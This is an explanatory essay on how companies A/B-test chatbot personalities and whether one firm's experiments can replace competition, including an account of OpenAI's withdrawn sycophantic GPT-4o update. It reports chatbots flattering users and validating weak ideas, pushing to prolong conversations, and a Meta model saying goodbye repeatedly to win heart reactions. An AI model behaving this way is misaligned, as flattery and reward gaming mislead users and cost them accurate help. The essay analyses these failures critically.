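# Testing chatbot personalities on users: can one company's experiments replace competition between companies?

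## How a chatbot's personality is tested on users, and why it might matter who does the testing

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to users' messages. Two equally capable chatbots can still treat people differently. One might praise a weak business plan that the other would criticize, or keep a conversation going when the other would answer and stop. A chatbot's personality, or character, is its consistent manner and judgment. The company behind the chatbot chooses this personality, and one way to do so is to run an experiment in which it gives different users different versions, measures how they respond, and keeps the version that scores best.

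Such an experiment is an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares their measured behavior. Each group, together with the version it receives, is called an arm of the test. Microsoft had run thousands of these tests by the time Kohavi, Deng and colleagues wrote *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), mostly on things like page design and the ranking of search results. A company that tests chatbot personalities is trying to decide how warm, candid and agreeable a chatbot should be with millions of people, which is partly a question about values.

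Economists usually expect companies to learn what people want by competing. A company that can test many chatbot personalities on its own users may be able to learn this without rivals. Or it may only get very good at raising one number, such as the share of users who return each day. Which is right depends on what a company can learn from such tests.

### What a personality variant is

A personality variant is a version of a model that differs in tone, warmth, agreeableness, candor or similar traits. The easiest way to make one is to write standing instructions, called a system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps give Claude one at the start of every conversation, and the company revises it periodically. The version in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells Claude to use a warm tone, to be willing to push back, and not to ask users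 to stay once they are ready to leave. Editing a few of those sentences creates a new variant without retraining the model.

The deeper way is post-training, the training after a model's general pre-training, which shapes how it behaves and speaks. Companies keep most of their recipes private, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published one in full. For each persona they wrote about ten statements in the first person, such as a humorous assistant's remark that it is not afraid to tease gently. A "teacher" model received the statements and answered a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answered the same prompts without them. Training then pushed the second model toward the teacher's answers and away from its own. In a last step the model produced 12,000 reflections on its own character and conversations with itself, and the researchers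 trained it on those too. They made 11 personas this way on three small open models, among them a loving one, a malicious one and a sycophantic one. (Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them, by flattery, agreement or validation, at the cost of accuracy or their interests.)

The new characters were harder to break than characters made by instructions alone. They also overrode much of what had distinguished the underlying models. Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 traits by how readily each model adopted them. The three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 on average before training and at 0.87 after training on the same personas. The models were small and the personas rather broad, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial systems. Still, they suggest that a chatbot's character depends a good deal on what its developer writes down and rewards.

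Making a chatbot warmer can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They retrained each model on real conversations whose answers they had rewritten in a warmer style, then asked it questions with checkable answers on general facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. Retraining three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style did not reduce accuracy comparably, so retraining alone does not explain the errors. Except for the smallest, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A company that tests a warmer variant on users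 may therefore give them less accurate answers without its usual checks revealing the problem.

### From candidate to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the testing steps more fully than any other developer's account. The company wrote it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. By then it had released five major updates to that model in about a year, all aimed at personality and helpfulness.

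Developers make candidate versions of a chatbot during post-training, when the model writes responses to prompts, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's scores cover, among other things, correctness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behavior, and whether users like the answer. Evidence of what users like comes from user signals, the data they leave while chatting: thumbs up or down, emoji reactions, choices between two answers, and replies. Most responses get no reaction, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people will prefer or react to, and use its predictions as the score.

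*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Meta that used the heart emoji, which users attached to roughly one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate the chance that a response would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of one chatbot that differed only in how much weight this estimate carried, and gave them to live users. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the one with moderate weight received 9.7% more of them and the one with heavy weight 28% more. The tone also became more cheerful. The heavily weighted version began saying goodbye often, sometimes turn after turn, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Its score for helpfulness, as professional raters would judge it, fell by 16%.

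Before users see a candidate, the developer checks it offline. OpenAI runs automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and experienced staff talk to the model at length in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of the safety tests are blocking evaluations, which a model must pass before release, whatever its other scores. In early 2025 these dealt mostly with malicious users seeking dangerous help, so a flattering personality would have passed.

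The company then assigns users to versions of the model at random. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which some eligible users receive the updated model and others keep the current one. Assignment has to be random because people who volunteer for a new version differ from people who don't. If the random groups are large enough, a difference in behavior greater than chance would explain must come from the model.

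Next, the company nearly always measures an engagement proxy, a behavior such as chatting longer or returning the next day that stands in for the value users get. The most valued proxy is retention, the share of users who come back after a set time. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, define day-X retention as the fraction of users who engage with the chatbot on the Xth day after their first conversation. Companies commonly aim at day 30, they write, but measuring it takes at least thirty days, and every user must keep the same chatbot throughout. Chai, the entertainment chatbot company where they worked, therefore first tested whether a candidate chatbot lengthened conversations over about twelve hours. Only candidates that beat the previous best went on to a thirty-day test with at least 10,000 new users in each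 group. This shortcut is sensible, but a personality that people would come to value over a month never reaches the slower test if they chat with it less on the first day.

Finally, the developer chooses which variant to keep. The measure or judgment it uses is called the selection criterion, and it may be a single number, a weighted mixture of numbers, or a manager's reading of several numbers alongside the testers' impressions. The tools that produce these numbers have become central to the business. OpenAI bought the testing platform Statsig in 2025, and according to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), the platform already played a central role in how the company shipped its products.

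### What a larger sample settles

Suppose a company tests its chatbot's current personality against a warmer one, giving each to 10,000 new users. On day 30, 40% of users return to the current version and 41% to the warmer one. Does the warmer personality bring more people back?

The answer turns on the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far the measured gap would stray from the true gap if the company repeated the test with fresh users. For two shares p₁ and p₂ and n users in each arm, it is

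SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

With these figures, the standard error of the difference is √(0.40 × 0.60/10,000 + 0.41 × 0.59/10,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.4 to +2.4 points. The warmer personality might be helping a good deal, or it might be driving a few people away. Even if its true advantage were one point, a test of this size would detect it only about three times in ten.

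With 100,000 users in each arm and the same percentages, the standard error falls to about 0.22 points, because ten times as many users reduce it by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. The interval then runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.4 points, which clearly excludes zero.

The formula assumes independent observations, an assumption that is easy to break. Han and colleagues assigned users to each arm but applied the formula to a million prompts per arm. Because one user sends many prompts, the prompts are not independent, and the intervals are probably too narrow. This hardly matters for the 28% gain in hearts, which is far outside the range of chance. The 9.7% gain passed the conventional threshold for significance by much less, so it deserves more caution.

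Large companies can run tests on very large samples. *SWIM* (2026) reports a seven-day test on 5% of the traffic of Kuaishou, a video app with more than 400 million daily users. A new method of ordering videos raised a seven-day retention measure by a relative 0.048%, with a 95% interval from 0.01% to 0.09%. If the measure started at 40%, that would be about two extra users in every ten thousand.

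The company could therefore test a hundred personalities at once. At 100,000 users each, the test would need ten million people, and OpenAI said in 2025 that its products served hundreds of millions. If none of the personalities had a real advantage, about five would still differ significantly at the 95% level by chance, and about half of those would look better. To avoid choosing one of these by mistake, the company would need a stricter threshold. The gap in the example with 100,000 users per arm is more than four and a half standard errors, so it would easily pass.

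A larger sample lets the company measure retention more precisely, but it doesn't show whether retention was the right thing to measure.

### Better numbers from worse search results

Kohavi and colleagues describe an unusually clear example from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. During an experiment, a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people who could not find what they wanted searched again, and the advertisements looked relatively useful beside such bad results. Bing's executives measured progress by revenue and by Bing's share of all queries, so the bug counted as a success by their own measures. More data would only have made them more confident of this, because the increases were real.

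Kohavi and colleagues explained the problem by breaking a month's queries down into users per month times sessions per user times queries per session. (A session ends after thirty minutes without activity.) The bug had raised queries per session, which a good search engine should *lower*, provided people still complete their tasks. The researchers recommended sessions per user as the key measure instead, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

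Sessions per user is closely related to retention, so a chatbot developer who tests on retention can fairly claim to have learned from Bing. But it is less certain how well the lesson applies to chatbots. People mostly use a search engine to complete a task, so returning to it is decent evidence that they succeeded. They may return to a chatbot because it solved their problem, because it agreed with them, or because they were lonely, and a retention figure doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

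The remaining factor, users per month, is a different problem because the company fixes the number of users in each arm when it designs the test. The test therefore cannot show whether a better product would attract more people. Kohavi and colleagues assume that it would. They compare the bug's gains to those of a shop that raises its prices, where revenue rises at first but customers later go to competitors. The comparison only works if there are competitors. The short-run numbers are misleading from a business point of view because the company is penalized for bad results, and that penalty comes from outside the experiment, largely from rival companies.

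### Hayek's case for rivals

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for relying on competition in a 1968 lecture, available in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He argued that competition is valuable because it reveals facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused, including which things count as goods in the first place. Its results are unpredictable, and some competitors must be disappointed. Hayek complained that textbook theory assumes everyone already knows which goods people want and what they cost to make. If that were true, competition would be a wasteful way of arriving at a known result.

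He contrasted this with a single organization, where only the managers' knowledge affects decisions and every member serves the same ranking of goals. A market can draw on what all its participants know, and it serves their various and conflicting goals.

Applied to chatbots, the argument is that nobody knows in advance how frank a chatbot should be with a grieving user, or when it should disagree with someone who has asked for encouragement. Separately owned developers should therefore commit to different answers, and users should be free to switch between developers. Anthropic, for example, has committed to instructing its chatbot not to ask users to stay. A company that chose between versions of its chatbot by conversation length would have a reason to delete that instruction.

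But Hayek's picture of an organization confined to what its managers know predates the modern A/B test. A company can now learn from experiments on millions of users, and its managers often misjudge which ideas will work. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of Kohavi's later book on such experiments, describes a simple change to Bing that sat neglected for months. When the company finally tested it, revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significant harm to the main measures of user experience. Nobody at Bing had foreseen this gain, and the company found it without needing a rival. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, notes that the case for free markets credits competition with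 both using knowledge scattered through society and creating new knowledge. In-house testing can plausibly do some of each.

Hayek's other point, about the single ranking of ends, is harder to address through testing. The same managers decide which personalities to build, which measure to apply and when to stop. A test with a hundred arms may give a company a great deal of within-firm variety (differences among the variants it tries or offers), but the company still selects among them by one criterion. Between-firm variety (differences among models from separately owned and managed companies) at least allows for more than one.

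Competition does not guarantee that companies will pursue different goals, since rivals can all try to raise the same metric. Hayek did not promise that competition finds the best values either. He conceded that a market does not generally satisfy the ends most people consider important before less important ones. He also held that nobody can check the benefits of competition in the cases where it is of interest, because nobody has a list of the facts it failed to discover. His lecture gives a reason to want several companies searching, but no estimate of how much the second or the fifth one contributes. Economists have since derived formal conditions under which the number of owners matters. For chatbots, the question is what rivals add if one company can try a hundred personalities.

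## When one owner's experiments can stand in for several firms: the theory and the evidence from radio

*The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1987) describes conditions under which a market with one firm would run as many research projects as a market with ten. This is the strongest economic argument that one company's experiments can replace competition between companies. Several economists had previously assumed that each firm runs only one project, so in their models fewer firms necessarily meant fewer projects. Sah and Stiglitz reasonably objected to that assumption, which doesn't fit a chatbot developer that can test a hundred personalities.

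### Why the number of firms can drop out

In Sah and Stiglitz's market, a firm may run as many projects as it likes, all aimed at the same innovation, and each project either succeeds or fails. Competition is winner-takes-all, meaning that a firm earns a prize only if no other firm succeeds. If two firms succeed, they undercut each other's prices until neither makes a profit, and their customers receive the whole benefit. (Economists call this kind of price-cutting Bertrand competition.)

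Now consider a firm deciding whether to add one more project. The project earns something only if it succeeds and every other project in the market fails. A second success is worthless to a firm that already has one, and a rival's success destroys the prize. So it makes no difference to the firm whether the other projects are its own or a rival's. If the market has n projects, each costing c and succeeding with probability p, and the prize is R, the last project is worth running as long as

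R × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ c.

This condition doesn't depend on the number of firms. Suppose each project costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of success, and the prize is $14 million. A fifth project has an 8.2% chance of being the only success, which makes it worth about $1.15 million, so some firm will run it. A sixth would be worth only about $0.92 million, so no firm will run it. The market ends up with five projects whether one firm runs them all or five firms run one each.

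An earlier version of the article, *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* (1986), extends the result to projects that use different methods or tend to fail together. But other outcomes are possible if some firms face tight limits on which projects they can run.

Sah and Stiglitz's result is about how much a market discovers, and they did not conclude that customers should be indifferent to the number of owners. In the example, the chance of at least one success is 67% with one owner or five. An owner that succeeds alone can charge a monopoly price for what it finds. With five owners, there is a 26% chance that two or more succeed and competition passes the gains to customers, which can't happen with one owner.

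Applied to chatbots, the argument is that a single developer has as much reason to look for a better personality as several rivals combined. This seriously challenges the common view that a company without competitors will stop looking. But the argument holds only under certain conditions, which economists have found to be rather strict.

### Where the result fails

In *A Note on the 'Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms'* (2000), Iidaka disputed Sah and Stiglitz's claim that the strong version of their result holds in a wide range of situations. In *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* (2002), Farrell, Gilbert and Katz identified two properties that make the strong version hold. A success must be worth nothing if any other project also succeeds, and a lone success must be worth the same however many firms there are.

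Chatbots don't satisfy either property very well. Several developers can improve their models' personalities in the same year and all earn more as a result. And a company with no rivals already has its users' subscriptions, so a better personality may add less to its income than to that of a newcomer who could win those users over.

Farrell and colleagues also analyzed other kinds of competition, including Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and share the market. Each additional firm reduces the sales over which any one firm can spread an improvement, which discourages research. But under Cournot competition a firm can profit from its own success even when others succeed, which encourages research. In their numerical example, the total number of projects rose until there were four firms and then fell, while expected welfare rose until there were six. Those turning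 points depend on the numbers they chose, so they can't be used to work out how many AI developers would be best, but the example does show that adding firms can help or hurt substantially.

In another case, the firms fixed prices together and split sales equally. Adding firms sometimes led to more projects but never raised expected welfare, because each success reached only the successful firm's share of customers. Similarly, a large chatbot developer that finds a better personality can give it to hundreds of millions of people the same week, whereas a small rival's discovery may reach only its own users.

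Competition can also lead a firm to diversify only to block rivals. If a patent shuts others out of a research path, a firm that expects to succeed on one path gains by pursuing a second to keep a competitor off it, even though society gets nothing from the second success. More variety in what firms try therefore does not always mean that competition is working well.

A single firm may have trouble running a wide search even if it wants to. Farrell and colleagues modeled a company as a hierarchy in which a proposed project needs approval at every level. In their simulation, a fifth of proposals are good, and each reviewer approves 60% of good ones and 40% of bad ones. With one level of review, 27% of approved projects are good. With three levels, 46% are good, but only 22% of the good proposals are approved. Adding levels to a small hierarchy increased the number of projects when reviews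 cost nothing, but every added level reduced it when each review cost about a sixth as much as a project. At that cost, firms with more than two levels did no research.

So larger hierarchies choose smaller portfolios under some conditions, mainly when review is expensive. This seems relevant to a developer that puts each candidate personality through automated tests, staff impressions, an A/B test and a manager's decision. These reviews probably improve the average personality it launches. But an unusual personality has to pass all four, so the developer could reject one that a small company with one reviewer might have launched.

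Perhaps the most important limit is that Farrell and colleagues considered only innovations that cut production costs. They chose this limit because, with new products, the value of trying several approaches is hard to separate from the value of offering customers variety. A cost reduction is also easy to recognize without judging what is good, whereas a company testing personalities has to decide what counts as success and may decide wrongly.

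### If the company judges by the wrong measure

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company has five candidate personalities, each with an independent 20% chance of being really better for users than the current one. The chance that at least one is better is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, whoever owns them.

The company also has to recognize the better personality. Suppose there is a 30% chance that its selection criterion is wrong and would make it discard any better candidate. Its chance of launching a better personality then falls from 67% to 47% (0.7 × 67%). Adding users to each arm doesn't raise this figure. Adding candidates does, but never above 70%, because a company with the wrong criterion would discard the better personality however many candidates it tested.

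Suppose instead that five companies each test one of the five candidates using their own criterion, and that each criterion is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. Each company then has a 14% chance of launching a better personality, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.86⁵, or 53%. That is only slightly higher than the 47% for one company, because with so few candidates, failure usually happens because none of them is better. With twenty candidates, the difference is much larger.

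| Companies sharing out 20 candidates | Candidates per company | Chance of a better launch, separate criteria | Chance of a better launch, one shared criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 10 | 86% | 69% |
| 5 | 4 | 93% | 69% |
| 20 | 1 | 95% | 69% |

In this example, a second company adds 17 percentage points, more than the next eighteen combined. When there are many candidates, a few independent judgments are enough.

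The benefit of having more companies depends mostly on their criteria being independent. If all the companies judge by the same criterion, they are all right or all wrong together, and five companies do no better than one. If there were only an even chance that all twenty companies had taken their criterion from the same place, the 95% would fall to 82%. So if AI companies rank their models by one common measure, the number of companies will overstate how much they add.

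The example favors rival companies in one respect, because the search is treated as a success if any of them launches a better personality, even if the others launch worse ones. But users benefit only if they can tell which personality is better and are willing to switch to it.

Strictly speaking, it also does not address ownership. The figures depend on the number of independent criteria, and one company could in principle have five teams, each judging by its own standard and launching its own choice. Some evidence on whether an owner would actually do this comes from the American media, where many stations and newspapers changed hands within a few years.

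### Fewer radio owners, more formats

The economist Peter Steiner argued in a 1952 article on radio that a single owner may offer listeners more variety than competitors would. Suppose a town has three stations, 800 people who will listen only to pop and 200 who will listen only to jazz. If the stations have separate owners, all three play pop, because a third of the pop audience, about 267 people, is larger than the whole jazz audience. An owner of all three gains no listeners from a second pop station, so it puts jazz on one station and reaches everybody.

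The argument depends on how picky listeners are. If the jazz fans would put up with pop when nothing else was on, the single owner could reach everybody with pop and would have no reason to offer jazz. Similarly, a chatbot company has a reason to offer a blunter personality if people who want one would otherwise leave, but not if they would grudgingly keep using the agreeable one.

Berry and Waldfogel (2001) showed in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* that theory alone cannot answer that question. In one of their examples, two rival stations both broadcast to the middle of the audience, and a merged owner moves them apart. In another, three independent stations cover the range of tastes, and a merged owner closes the middle one. In a third, the owner keeps its two stations closer together than it would like, to avoid leaving a gap that a newcomer could fill.

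A change in the law let Berry and Waldfogel observe what owners did. Before 1996, a company could own at most three or four stations in one local market. The Telecommunications Act of that year raised the limit to between five and eight, with higher limits in markets with more stations. Berry and Waldfogel used this difference in limits to compare 243 markets in 1993 and 1997. In markets with more than 30 stations, the average number of owners fell from about 30 to 21, while the number of formats (such as country or top 40) rose by 4.2. In markets with fewer than 15 stations, ownership barely changed and the number of formats rose by 2.7.

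Their statistical tests showed clearly that consolidation led to fewer new stations but more formats for each station on the air. The evidence that it raised the total number of formats was weaker. Their main test showed an increase of roughly one format for every seven owners who disappeared, but in most of their other checks the effect was indistinguishable from chance, and in one it was negative. Still, none of the tests that used the change in the law showed that mergers significantly reduced the number of formats. On this evidence, a single owner can maintain the variety that several owners would have provided, with less duplication.

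But the number of formats depends on how stations are classified. Berry and Waldfogel counted rock and alternative as two formats, although nearly half of the thirty most-played songs on rock stations were also among the thirty most-played on alternative stations. Pairs of stations with the same local owner were also more likely than other pairs to have similar but not identical formats (28% against 18%). This pattern is consistent with owners crowding their stations together to keep newcomers out, although they may also have saved money by running similar stations.

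Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, avoided the problem by using playlists from 1,094 music stations between 1998 and 2001 to measure how much pairs of stations in the same city and format played the same artists. After one company bought both stations in a pair, each gave about 7 percentage points more of its playlist to artists that the other did not play. The change came within six months of the merger, with no sign of a trend beforehand.

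These results are what Steiner would have predicted, but the merged stations also tended to move closer to their remaining competitors, and the variety of artists across the whole format did not rise. The pair's combined audience grew by taking listeners from other stations, while the format's total audience stayed the same. Variety rose (by 7%) only where one company came to own every station Sweeting observed in the format. Owners that still had competitors apparently preferred to take listeners from them rather than attract people no station was serving.

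The effect on listeners seems to have been small. Jeziorski (2012), in *Effects of Mergers in Two-sided Markets*, estimated that the mergers of 1996 to 2006 made listeners 0.2% better off, with a 0.3% gain from extra variety and a small loss from changes in advertising. Advertisers lost 21% a year.

Radio therefore gives modest support to the idea that one owner can replace several, but there are two reasons to be careful in applying it to chatbots. First, none of the stations in Sweeting's sample closed during the period, which he attributes to the scarcity of broadcast licenses. An owner who had paid for a license had good reason to keep broadcasting something. A chatbot company has no such reason to maintain a personality that few people use, and can withdraw it quickly. Second, all these owners were selling audiences to advertisers, before and after the mergers. The studies show how owners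 with that common aim arrange their products, but not what happens when owners have different aims.

### Variety of viewpoint

A company might offer a cheerful chatbot and a dry one that both tell every user their business plan is brilliant. These chatbots would differ in format but not in viewpoint, which is what matters for a chatbot's values. American regulators disagree about whether viewpoint diversity requires competition. According to *Competition, Market Failure, and Doublethink in News Markets* (Stutz, 2025), the Department of Justice holds that competition sets the level of viewpoint diversity in news markets, while the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, holds that individual firms can set it on their own.

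Ho and Quinn (2009), in *Viewpoint Diversity and Media Consolidation*, measured newspapers' political viewpoints using their editorials about US Supreme Court decisions. They collected more than 1,600 positions that 25 large newspapers took between 1988 and 2004, and recorded whether each position agreed with the majority of the justices or with the minority. This let them place every newspaper on the same liberal-to-conservative scale as the justices, as if it had voted on the cases, and follow it over time. There were five changes of ownership among these papers during the period.

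In three of the five cases, Ho and Quinn found no sign that the acquired paper's views moved toward those of its new owner's other papers. After the *New York Times* bought the *Boston Globe*, the two papers' views, which had been indistinguishable, drifted apart. The remaining case, in Atlanta, is the most useful for thinking about chatbots. The *Atlanta Journal* and the *Atlanta Constitution* had one owner but separate editorial boards, and their views diverged sharply during the 1990s. In 2001 the owner merged the boards, and the combined paper's views were clearly between the old ones.

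The merged board had so much trouble agreeing that the paper stopped running unsigned editorials around 2006, according to an account by the two researchers that Stanford Law School published. Signed columns replaced them and split along the old liberal and conservative lines. Readers of the single paper may well have seen more viewpoints than readers of either paper had before.

The Atlanta case suggests that the number of independent judges can matter more than the number of owners, as in the arithmetic of the twenty candidates. A chatbot company could imitate Atlanta by giving several teams authority over different personalities. But Atlanta is one case, and five ownership changes are too few to establish a general rule. Most of the five joined papers in different cities, where the owner had little to gain from making them different. Ho and Quinn measured editorials, so their results don't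 show whether news coverage converged.

The case also shows that such an arrangement is fragile. The two boards were independent only as long as the owner wished, and one decision ended their independence. In *Viewpoint diversity and media ownership*, a reply to Ho and Quinn, the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker gave other reasons for dispersing ownership, including that it safeguards democracy. Such a safeguard has value even in years when it doesn't measurably change what people read.

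In a more recent study of local television, *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi (2026) examined how news programs changed when one of the three largest American station owners bought a station. They searched transcripts of nearly all local newscasts for the names of local places and politicians, and compared changes at purchased stations with changes at stations that had not been sold. Sinclair's stations cut coverage of local events by about 10%, Nexstar's increased it by a similar amount, and Gray's showed no significant change. The three companies were similar in size and in the same business, under the same regulations, yet Sinclair and Nexstar made opposite choices. Separate owners can evidently disagree about what a product should be, even when their commercial incentives look much alike.

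Viewers hardly responded. Martin and colleagues could rule out a fall of more than about 2.7% in the news audience of the stations that Sinclair bought, and they could not distinguish the effect on Nexstar's audience from the effect on Sinclair's. A manager looking at ratings would have seen almost no difference between an owner who cut local coverage and one who expanded it, so an experiment that measured only audience size would have missed the change. But competition can't discipline an owner either if viewers don't switch channels.

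### What rivals may supply

Even if one company can generate and test a great many personalities, rivals may still supply five things, some of which are harder than others for the company to provide for itself.

1. Rivals may bring different candidates, including personalities that nobody at the first company would have proposed. A company can replace this contribution most easily, as long as its own reviews don't weed out everything unusual before users see it.
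2. They may apply different selection criteria, and so keep a personality that the first company's measure would reject. To do this alone, a company would need separate teams that judge by separate standards, and it would have to launch what each of them chose.
3. Rivals give users a choice, which an A/B test does not. A user who can go elsewhere may leave over something that the company never thought to measure, though only if the user notices it.
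4. They may expose blind spots from outside. A competitor has a commercial reason to find and publicize faults that a company's own staff have missed or would rather not look for.
5. Rivals keep alternatives alive when one decision-maker errs. A company can withdraw every personality but one on the same day, and if it has kept the wrong one, its users will need somewhere else to go.

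## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new personality that had won its A/B test, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people so heavily. The company had plenty of variety among its own candidates but chose badly, and how that happened is unusually well documented.

OpenAI published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the week it withdrew the update, and a longer account on May 2. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reconstructed the decision for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. The accounts agree on most points but differ on how clearly staff had warned about flattery.

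### How the company chose HH

By spring 2025, OpenAI paid close attention to how many people returned to ChatGPT each day or week. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that tracking usage had been controversial when the company started doing it in early 2023. Until then, staff had judged their work mostly by whether a demonstration impressed people, and some didn't see why usage mattered.

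For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. Each had a slightly different training recipe, meant to improve its science, coding or vaguer traits such as intuition. The company kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave them to some users in an A/B test. A version staff called HH clearly won. Four employees said users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

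The people who received HH also returned more often, which might have eased a manager's worry that people enjoy flattery in the moment and then tire of it. The two results would have seemed to confirm each other.

The last check was a hands-on "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team told the Times that HH felt off, and that it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a channel on the company's internal messaging system to discuss the sycophancy.

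OpenAI described a weaker warning. It said that some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but that none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both versions could be true if staff discussed sycophancy among themselves without recording it as a test result. The difference affects how much blame the managers deserve, because it is easier to excuse overruling a vague unease than a specific and correct diagnosis. Either way, people whose job was to judge the chatbot's character had doubts before launch, and the company went ahead because users in the test had liked HH.

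### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH to everyone on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The company did little else to announce it because it expected users to find the change fairly subtle.

Users began complaining right away that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential.

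By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Most users therefore had HH for about four days.

### How the training went wrong

OpenAI combines several scores, called reward signals, in post-training, and one primary signal had been limiting sycophancy. The April update added another signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes rate agreeable responses more highly, and OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the primary signal's influence.

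An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the primary signal stays exactly the same. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan, and the model could give a candid reply or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid reply 8 and the flattering reply 6, so training favors candor by 2 points. The new signal scores the candid reply 3 and the flattering reply 7. If the developer gives the new signal a weight of w, the totals are

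candid: 8 + 3w  flattering: 6 + 7w.

With a weight of 0.2, the candid reply still scores higher, 8.6 to 7.4. Above 0.5, the flattering reply gets the higher score, and training starts to make the model flatter people.

Besides the thumbs signal, the update included candidate improvements to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and its use of fresher data. OpenAI tests many such adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Each of these changes had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

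In the example, a thumbs signal with a weight of 0.2 cuts the candid reply's lead from 2 points to 1.2. Suppose two other changes would each reduce the lead by another 0.8 points. The candid reply stays ahead with any one or two of the changes, but with all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.4. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would see three improvements and no sign of sycophancy.

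It is less clear how much the other changes contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH after the launch blamed the ratings, because training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. As in Meta's test with hearts, the model learned to do whatever earned the reaction, including things the developer did not want.

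*OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the Times investigation, says OpenAI optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction. The evidence on HH supports a narrower claim. OpenAI added a training signal that rewarded approval, then used the rate at which people returned to compare finished candidates. This distinction matters for judging the company's intentions, but it may matter less for the result. A company that makes many versions and keeps the one people return to most is selecting for return, whether or not it trained any of them for that purpose.

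### Why the tests didn't reveal it

OpenAI saw no problem when it tested the changes separately because the problem came from combining them. But the company also tested the finished model, offline and on users, and those results looked good too.

Offline testing missed the problem because the launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process. The lack of a sycophancy test is a little surprising, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI did have tests for other misbehavior, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

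A deeper problem with the A/B test was that it relied partly on the same judgment as the training. OpenAI judged its A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two responses, and patterns of use, and it had just trained HH on the ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably earn more of them in a test, so a good score on them was weak evidence that the model had improved. The training and the test were likely to have the same errors, as companies do when they share a criterion.

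Flattery is also hard to recognize from a single conversation. Someone who hears that their business plan has potential can't easily tell whether the chatbot would say the same about almost any plan. Once HH was public, people could compare their experiences and try deliberately silly ideas on it. Participants in an A/B test normally have no reason to do either, and may not know they are in a test.

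Another difficulty is that the test measured averages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the test users liked HH, while OpenAI's most vocal users hated it after the launch. Both can be true, because if 60% of users mildly prefer a new personality to the old one and 40% strongly dislike it, the new one still wins a vote. Neither OpenAI nor the Times gave the size of HH's lead or the length of the test, so most users might have gone on preferring HH.

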